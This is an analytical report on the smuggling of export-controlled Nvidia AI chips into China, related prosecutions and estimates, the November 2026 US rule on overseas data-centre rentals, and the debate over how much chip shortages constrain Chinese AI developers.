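Chinese developers that cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips can buy smuggled ones. Unlike chips rented abroad, these enter China without the required American licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling them inside China is not illegal, so dealers advertise openly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the report describes these figures as unreliable.

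### How the chips reach China

Smugglers need a buyer outside China that seems to qualify for chips without a licence. CNAS describes small operations in which a shell company buys chips from a reseller and sends them to China. In larger operations, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy directly from a server maker or Nvidia, and forward part of the order to China. A real cloud company can place bigger orders because it has data centres to show a suspicious supplier.

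The buyer tells the supplier that it will use the chips itself. After delivery, a shipping company can repack the chips and declare them as something else. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

The Washington non-profit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts. The criminal cases involve far larger quantities.

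### Two prosecutions

In October 2025, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

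Much of the order never arrived, but prosecutors think about $50 million worth of chips reached China through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. Epoch AI estimates that this was 1,776 chips, almost as many as the 2,048 H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3. Prosecutors also charged two other men in the same investigation, and allege that workers for one of them, Fanyue Gong, replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

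The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang arranged for a South-East Asian company to order servers in its own name. Super Micro sent them through Taiwan to that company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

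Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips at $31,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The smugglers may have been hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline.

The orders grew so large that Super Micro's compliance staff stopped some shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on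 the dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors still have to prove their case against the others. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and argues that the three men deceived it.

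Prosecutors have brought other cases. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand.

### Estimates of the total

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It used press reports to guess how many shell companies and fake cloud providers were operating and how much each bought, then ran a simulation that varied these guesses. In the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year and 6% of the compute for serving models. The share is higher for training because the other chips China acquired included the H20, which is weak at training.

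In April 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate averages two calculations, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain and the other on sales inside China.

The first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the Super Micro servers reached China. It also includes 50,000 chips that the Singapore company Megaspeed could not be shown to have, of which anywhere from none to all may have gone to China. Taking the middle of each range reduces the total to about 190,000. Epoch AI then assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate and that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of all smuggling:

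190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all these assumptions, gives a median of about 530,000. The result depends mostly on how much of the smuggling investigators and journalists have found. If they have found 80%, the same calculation gives 190,000, and if they have found 10%, it gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its guess at this share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for chip smuggling.

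The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by their average sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds chips that companies brought in without a dealer. This method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk made a lower estimate for the same period, 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for its calculation of sales inside China.

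Trade records offer a separate way to estimate smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips. Some of the difference could come from how the two countries record goods in transit. But it is also consistent with smuggling, because smugglers have more reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

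Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. If the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, smuggling supplied about 35% of the total. The share is 19% with the low estimate and 57% with the high one. The median estimate equals three times the arithmetic power of all the H20s China had imported before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

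The share has probably fallen since then. Even if all 660,000 were still running in October 2026, they would make up only about 14% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, which also counts chips rented abroad. The 14% excludes any chips smuggled in 2026.

None of these estimates shows how many smuggled chips went to developers of open-weight models. Other companies bought smuggled chips too. One broker told reporters about an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

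### The claims about DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

No court has found that any of the five developers used smuggled chips. The evidence against three of them comes from officials and anonymous sources.

| Claim | Type of evidence | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia | Official assertion, from an unnamed official | No response to Reuters |
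| Smugglers took servers apart abroad and reassembled them for DeepSeek | Anonymous sources | No public reply found in the accounts of the claim |
| Moonshot acquired servers with GB300s | Official assertion, from Michael Kratsios | No response to requests for comment |
| Alibaba received some of the Super Micro servers | Anonymous sources | Denies it |

The Information reported in December 2025, citing six people, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. By their account, Nvidia or its partners first installed and tested the chips in South-East Asian data centres. Dealers then took the servers apart, got the parts through customs under false pretences and reassembled the servers in China.

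Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centres" and called the idea far-fetched, but promised to follow up any reports. The Super Micro case has since made the idea more believable. If prosecutors are right, smugglers were deceiving inspectors on a large scale in 2025, though they used dummy servers in warehouses instead of real servers that they later removed.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, according to Arab News. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. Nor would the official say how DeepSeek had obtained them, so The Information's account of the route remained unconfirmed. The location matters because DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells legally in Malaysia, whereas any in Inner Mongolia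 were almost certainly smuggled.

Technical evidence followed in November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Training starts from random numbers that depend partly on the hardware used to generate them, and traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. The researchers searched for the settings that best reproduced the traces. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The researchers confirmed the match on real Blackwells for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

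This is good evidence that the developers had access to Blackwells. But generating the starting numbers is a tiny part of training a model, and the pattern would be the same on a chip in China or Malaysia. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the pattern does not show where training took place, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. Owen adds that the researchers ruled out an AMD chip for only one of the models.

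According to an unconfirmed transcript, Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", which is the closest thing to an admission. The transcript's figures for DeepSeek's stock at the start of 2026 allow for only about 2,000 Blackwells beyond the chips in the company's own papers, which is at the low end of what The Information reported. Even a small smuggled cluster could matter a great deal to DeepSeek, because 2,000 Blackwells could pretrain V4-Pro in about ten weeks at the efficiency the company achieved with V3.

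The US government has not publicly charged DeepSeek with export violations, but this is weak evidence of innocence because diplomacy also affects such decisions. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House kept the company off the Entity List to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

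The claim that smuggled chips reached Alibaba is weaker. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who identified the buyer in the Super Micro case as OBON, a Bangkok company, and Alibaba as one of several final customers. Quartz notes that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities have not publicly accused either. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

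### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, Alibaba's supplier in Malaysia, is also suspected of smuggling. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia inspected its sites and found servers containing about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the other 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than five times the stock Liang described for DeepSeek.

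Nobody has shown that these 50,000 chips went to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which adds to the suspicion. But a company with such ties could also have made money by renting the chips out legally in Malaysia.

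Megaspeed was a central subject when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators asked about Nvidia's sales to the company and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

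Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang first acknowledged the smuggling of his company's advanced chips to China in his Senate testimony, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission matters because Nvidia has a commercial reason to play the problem down. But by then two men had pleaded guilty to smuggling its chips, and his statement does not help establish how many reached China or who used them.

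In his opening statement at the hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott grouped smuggling with Chinese developers' remote use of rented chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such use had generally been legal until the month before the hearing, and the smuggling estimates do not include it.

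### What a developer pays for smuggled chips

Markups on smuggled chips have varied widely. Epoch AI lists one case in which a broker sold servers for $230 million, 28% more than the manufacturer's price of about $180 million, and another in which servers worth $50 million sold for $103 million. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so smuggled chips were apparently plentiful enough that year to keep rents low.

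By late October 2026, smuggled chips were much scarcer than two years earlier, and a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the black market. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had ordered such servers from an American supplier for about $243,000 each. At these prices, a cluster of 2,048 H200s would cost about $230 million on the black market, compared with $62 million from the supplier. The difference is about half of what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

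Buyers of smuggled chips also take on more risk, because they cannot safely ask Nvidia for repairs or replacements, and a server that was taken apart and reassembled may be less reliable. If 5% of the chips in that cluster failed in a year, replacing them at the black-market price would cost about $11 million. The Decoder reported that Nvidia was also developing software to track the location of Blackwell chips, which could make smuggled ones harder to use.

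Clusters of smuggled chips can be large enough to train a competitive model. A New York Times investigation in 2024 found companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one order for 2,000. The Super Micro case suggests that much larger quantities were available in 2025.

Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks may be harder to smuggle than eight-chip servers. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's suppliers preferred the eight-chip servers because they are easier to move and maintain. These servers give a developer Blackwell's fast arithmetic for pretraining, but much less of the speedup that the racks' faster links between chips provide in reinforcement learning and serving.

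## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By late 2026, chips rented abroad supplied perhaps a fifth to a third of Chinese companies' AI compute. On 16 November, BIS filed a rule to restrict these rentals, and it took effect on 19 November.

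### How much a data centre can rent out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers data centres serving the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The bureau will decide on applications case by case. The rule does not treat remote use itself as an export.

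"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives similar figures of about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips under the limit | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | Time to pretrain a model like Kimi K3 |
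|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 21 weeks | 16 months |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 21 weeks | 16 months |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 214 | 33 weeks | 25 months |

The times assume that each chip runs at the same share of its peak 8-bit speed as DeepSeek's H800s did. The B300 does worst because BIS uses each chip's highest TPP at any precision, and the B300's comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is little help in pretraining. A developer that wants to stay under the limit would do better with H200s, which also have faster memory than H100s.

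Such a cluster is too small to pretrain a leading model in a reasonable time, but it could fine-tune one or serve users. If each copy of Kimi K3 ran on 64 chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for H20s, 757 H200s could run 11 copies.

The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If so, two start-ups that each rented 400 H100s in the same building would together exceed it. The limit also applies across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one large cluster among several buildings.

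Sites without such links count separately. A developer could rent 757 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and serve users from all of them, because each copy of a model works independently. Pretraining one model across the ten sites would require them to exchange corrections at every step, and the connections needed for that would probably count as links. Reinforcement learning is less clear, because sites that only generate attempts can work separately for a while but need regular copies of the updated model.

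### Chips already in use

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later wants to rent them to Alibaba. It would then need a licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with the original exporter. American export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

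Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". This threat gives BIS the most power over operators that want to buy more American chips. An operator that has all the chips it needs and plans to close in a few years has less to lose, though few AI data centres are likely to be in that position.

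BIS also suggests in the rule that some earlier rentals were illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these rentals "contestable", and Wiley's account of the 2009 and 2014 opinions supports the view that export controls had generally not barred remote access. If BIS is right, operators could face penalties for services they believed were legal.

### Five countries with stricter requirements

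Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or tougher chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

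| What a Chinese developer wants to rent | Does the owner's supplier need a licence for new chips? |
|---|---|
| 757 H100s from a Japanese company in Japan | No |
| 2,000 H100s from a Japanese company in Japan | Yes |
| 757 H100s from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, because of the location |
| 757 H100s from an American company in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| 2,000 H100s from an American company in Malaysia | Yes |
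| 2,000 H100s from an American company in the United States | Apparently not |

The examples assume that the data centre has no other Chinese customers. The result in the last row follows because the rule, like the older controls, applies only to exports. The H20 also seems to be outside the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that the control on data centres covers the existing categories of advanced chips, and the H20 falls just below their thresholds. A Chinese company could therefore still rent H20s abroad, mainly for serving models.

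The rule also leaves chip designers in certain countries fewer ways to persuade a manufacturer such as TSMC that their chips do not need a licence. A Chinese company that set up a design office in South-East Asia would therefore find it harder to have its own advanced chips made abroad.

The rule is an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could then change the limit or the definition of linked sites.

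### What the companies said publicly

Tencent was the first large Chinese company to describe the likely harm. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of computing power "sets everyone back in China", according to Kok and colleagues. Tencent said a future generation of its Hunyuan model might take longer to develop. But METROHK's *Tencent Says New Chip Restrictions Will Not Affect Cloud Revenue* (2026) reports that the company did not expect a material effect on its cloud revenue. This suggests Tencent relied on overseas chips more to train its own models than to serve cloud customers.

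A day later, Alibaba's Eddie Wu warned that the company might scale back its data-centre target for 2032. His warning is poor evidence about when the next Qwen models will come out.

Both companies were speaking to investors, and executives can get into legal trouble for misleading them, which makes the statements more credible than rumours. But a warning about a new American rule also gives a company an excuse if its next model is late or disappointing.

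### What insiders told reporters

The most specific claims about open-weight developers come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources said Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027 at the usual pace and in mid-2027 or later at the slower one.

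Two people also told Reuters Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It had not done so. One of them said Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The rule cannot explain much of the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. Z.ai had meant to release the model that month but still had to finish training it. The same source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation.

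Z.ai did release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is right, Z.ai improved its products without waiting for a much larger training run.

### Lenders and landlords

Some of the earliest effects were on finance and construction. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Moonshot had also cancelled its $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. These decisions cost the companies something, so they are better evidence than forecasts would be that lenders and suppliers were taking the rule seriously.

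In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), Ronit Jain said that Asian operators serving Chinese companies had "excess capacity" and were trying to sell it to American buyers. Jain runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for AI computing power. Its index put the rent of a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%.

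Jain's company would benefit from more trade in spare capacity, and he declined to name any buyers or sellers. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Chinese companies had been hurrying to rent chips before the rule came out, so part of the fall could be the end of that rush. Existing services could continue during the 90 days, so the small drop does not show that the rule will have little effect.

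A server with eight B300s cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market in late November, according to Stan. That is about $425,000 per chip, enough to rent one abroad around the clock for almost seven years at Liquid Compute's price. If a developer lost access to rented chips, replacing them with smuggled ones would be extremely expensive.

### How close this comes to a natural experiment

The November rule comes closer to a natural experiment than any earlier change in the controls. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one condition for some people or companies, and researchers compare what happens to them with what happens to others. When the United States barred the H800 in 2023, Chinese developers could keep using the ones they had bought, and when it allowed the H200, Beijing held back the imports. The new rule could cut off capacity that developers are already using,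 and it takes effect on a known date. Beijing's import restrictions do not apply to chips that stay abroad.

The rule also affects companies to different degrees. If computing power limits how fast companies can release better models, those that rented heavily abroad, such as Moonshot, should slow down more than those with their own chips in China, such as DeepSeek. If Moonshot kept releasing equally large improvements every six months with much less computing power, it would be hard to argue that chips had been holding it back.

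The reported numbers allow a rough check. If development time depended only on computing power, a company that lost 30% of its chips would need about 43% more time, so six months would become about eight and a half. Moonshot would have to lose half its computing power for six months to become twelve. A loss that large is plausible for a start-up that depends on rented chips, and Cornelißen, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. But the calculation leaves out data, staff and better methods, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its computing power is abroad.

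American developers were also making distillation harder at the same time. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot began using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes the government and American AI companies clamping down together. If a Chinese model is delayed in 2027, the cause could be either the data centre rule or the limits on distillation.

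The two restrictions also reinforce each other. Distillation gives a developer worked answers that another company has already generated. Without them, the developer has to produce more of its own training examples by having its model make many attempts and keeping the good ones, which takes chips. Safeguards against distillation therefore increase the need for computing power just as the rule reduces the supply, so even perfect records of each company's chips would not fully separate the two effects.

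Comparisons between companies will also have problems. Ho expects Chinese developers to compete fiercely for the chips inside China. He told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. If Moonshot loses its chips in South-East Asia and outbids others for chips in China, DeepSeek could slow down too, although it did not depend on the overseas chips. Comparing the two companies would then understate the rule's harm.

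Developers also had time to prepare, since *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported at the end of August that Washington was considering such limits. Some companies may have trained models earlier than planned or saved up training data, which would hide the rule's effect for the first few months. Washington was meanwhile acting against particular suppliers. Malaysia advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Alibaba's supplier Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026). Alibaba could therefore lose access to chips because of the blacklisting even if BIS approved every licence under the new rule.

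The insiders' forecasts also warrant caution. Their companies may want BIS to relax the rule while the comment period is open, and their investors will ask why a model is late. The Moonshot forecast also describes a complete loss of overseas computing power, which may not happen because BIS could grant licences and small clusters remain legal without one.

By early December the rule was only two weeks old, and most of the models that companies were about to release had already been in training for months. The first useful evidence of the rule's effect will probably come after the 90-day period ends in February. Release dates alone will not be enough to judge that effect, because a company can stay on schedule by releasing a smaller model.

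### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS calls the new rule a "logical extension" of the older controls, which already applied when a Chinese company bought chips for a subsidiary abroad. The argument is strong on this point, because if the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, it should not matter who owns the chips. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, made the same argument for a bill on remote access that has passed the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

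BIS justifies the rule on national security grounds, arguing that advanced models can support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Chinese companies probably use most of the computing power they rent for ordinary commercial purposes, and the rule exempts one of these, commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. But the same chips can train both recommender systems and language models, so a data centre operator has to know what its customer is running. This could be difficult to check for a company like ByteDance, which trains both.

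Much of the harm falls on other countries. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that lenders and investors are reassessing the risks. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Supporters can reply that operators may apply for licences and that American customers might take the spare capacity. That is reasonable while chips are scarce, but less helpful to a Malaysian operator that has no Chinese customers and still needs a licence for every shipment.

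Critics also expect the rule to speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect a short-term shortage but a stronger incentive to develop domestic chips. Lau predicted that Chinese supply would eventually catch up, according to Caixin's *Tencent's Investment in AI Drags Down Profits* (2026). Yet Beijing was pushing companies towards Chinese chips long before November, and more demand will not quickly increase supply if SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity. The objection is more convincing over five or ten years, because Chinese companies that rent American chips have less reason to pay for the software and factories that would let them do without those chips.

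The rule will probably hurt start-ups that publish their models the most. Ho thinks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are in the best position because they invested early in data centres and hardware in China. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent from those rivals. This may suit American officials who want to slow the best Chinese models, because Moonshot makes the leading one. Developers elsewhere who build on Moonshot's or MiniMax's models would also lose out, or at least wait longer for better ones.

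Chinese developers can also get around the rule by using chips inside the United States, using small unconnected clusters or smuggling chips. American data centres are the most obvious gap, though Chinese companies had mostly avoided them even before the rule. Congress could close some of these gaps. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill. The possibility of another change gives a Chinese developer planning a training run in 2027 a reason to avoid long rental contracts, even where BIS still allows them.

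## The disagreement over how binding the shortage was

Analysts generally agree that Chinese developers have had fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, but they disagree about how much this has held back their models and how much of the shortage comes from American policy.

### The five developers compared

| Developer | Main source of chips | Where the shortage showed | Ways round it | Strength of the evidence |
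|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to early 2025 | Its own A100s and H800s | Size of the training cluster | Mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit arithmetic, calculating while data travels | Strong: its engineers' papers |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Nvidia chips, including Blackwells of unknown origin; Huawei chips for serving | Size of models, number of experiments | Cheaper attention, 4-bit experts, moving serving to Huawei chips | Medium: the V3.2 paper and an unconfirmed transcript |
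| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba's data centres, plus rented chips in Malaysia | Research experiments | Sharing chips between models, designing its own chips | Medium: a public remark by the team's technical lead, with only a rough estimate |
| Moonshot AI | Rented chips, partly abroad | Serving Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights, linear attention, letting others serve the model | Strong for serving, weaker for training |
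| Z.ai | Mostly rented chips, including many Chinese ones | Serving | Chinese chips, higher prices, a cap on subscriptions | Strong: company reports, though Z.ai blames global supply |
| MiniMax | Rented cloud services | Probably serving | Linear attention, more efficient reinforcement learning | Weak: price rises and a falling margin |

Serving problems are the best documented, partly because customers notice them at once. Outsiders know about the lost experiments at Alibaba and DeepSeek only because Lin Junyang and Liang Wenfeng talked about them. Research at the other companies may have suffered just as much.

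### Compute as the main limit

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations holds that America's lead rests only on computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), he argued that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind each year. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

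David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told a Senate committee much the same in June. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) pointed out that Chinese executives complain of shortages, the Chinese government complains about the controls, and brokers go to great lengths to smuggle chips. He called these "signs of a policy that is biting".

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, adds an argument about timing, which Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) summarises. AI already helps to build the next generation of AI, and models may eventually build their successors without people. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Anthropic also argues that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down too.

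Complaints and smuggling are weaker evidence than Feith suggests. They show that Chinese companies want more chips, as almost every AI company does, but not how much those chips would improve their models. McGuire's list of China's strengths is also doubtful, because Liang told investors that DeepSeek trailed American companies in high-quality data prepared by people, which more chips would not supply directly.

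Events in 2026 also went against one of McGuire's judgements. He wrote that Beijing's refusal to import H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", probably meant to persuade Washington to approve better chips. Washington approved H200s, but Beijing still kept most of them out. Feith allowed for this resistance in his testimony, suggesting that some officials might be holding out for Blackwells.

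### Serving as the bottleneck

A different view is that the controls make it hard for Chinese companies to run models for many users, but do much less to stop them from training good ones. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) said that a lack of hardware had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models, based on benchmarks where Chinese and American models were fairly close. As evidence that running models was harder, it cited DeepSeek, which had to restrict access to its API after releasing R1, and a Tencent Cloud executive who said that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI.

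Later cases fit this account. Asia Society distinguishes building a model from "serving it to the planet" and cites Z.ai, which limited usage after releasing GLM-4.7. Kimi K3's waiting list, which came later, also fits the account.

The pattern is also to be expected, because a developer needs enough chips for one competitive training run, however many its rivals have, while the need for serving chips grows with every new user. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls the number needed for training "critical mass". CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. But if the trend continues, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, and China would need far more chips to maintain critical mass.

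AI Frontiers also cited media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused, which is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage. State-owned companies had invested heavily in data centres and often managed them badly, and many medium-sized sites were too unreliable to serve models at scale. The article suggests that the controls may have contributed by signalling to state-owned companies that AI chips were worth having, though it describes the evidence for this as weak. Idle chips in a badly run provincial data centre are little help to a developer that needs thousands of well-connected ones, so the national total may overstate what developers can use.

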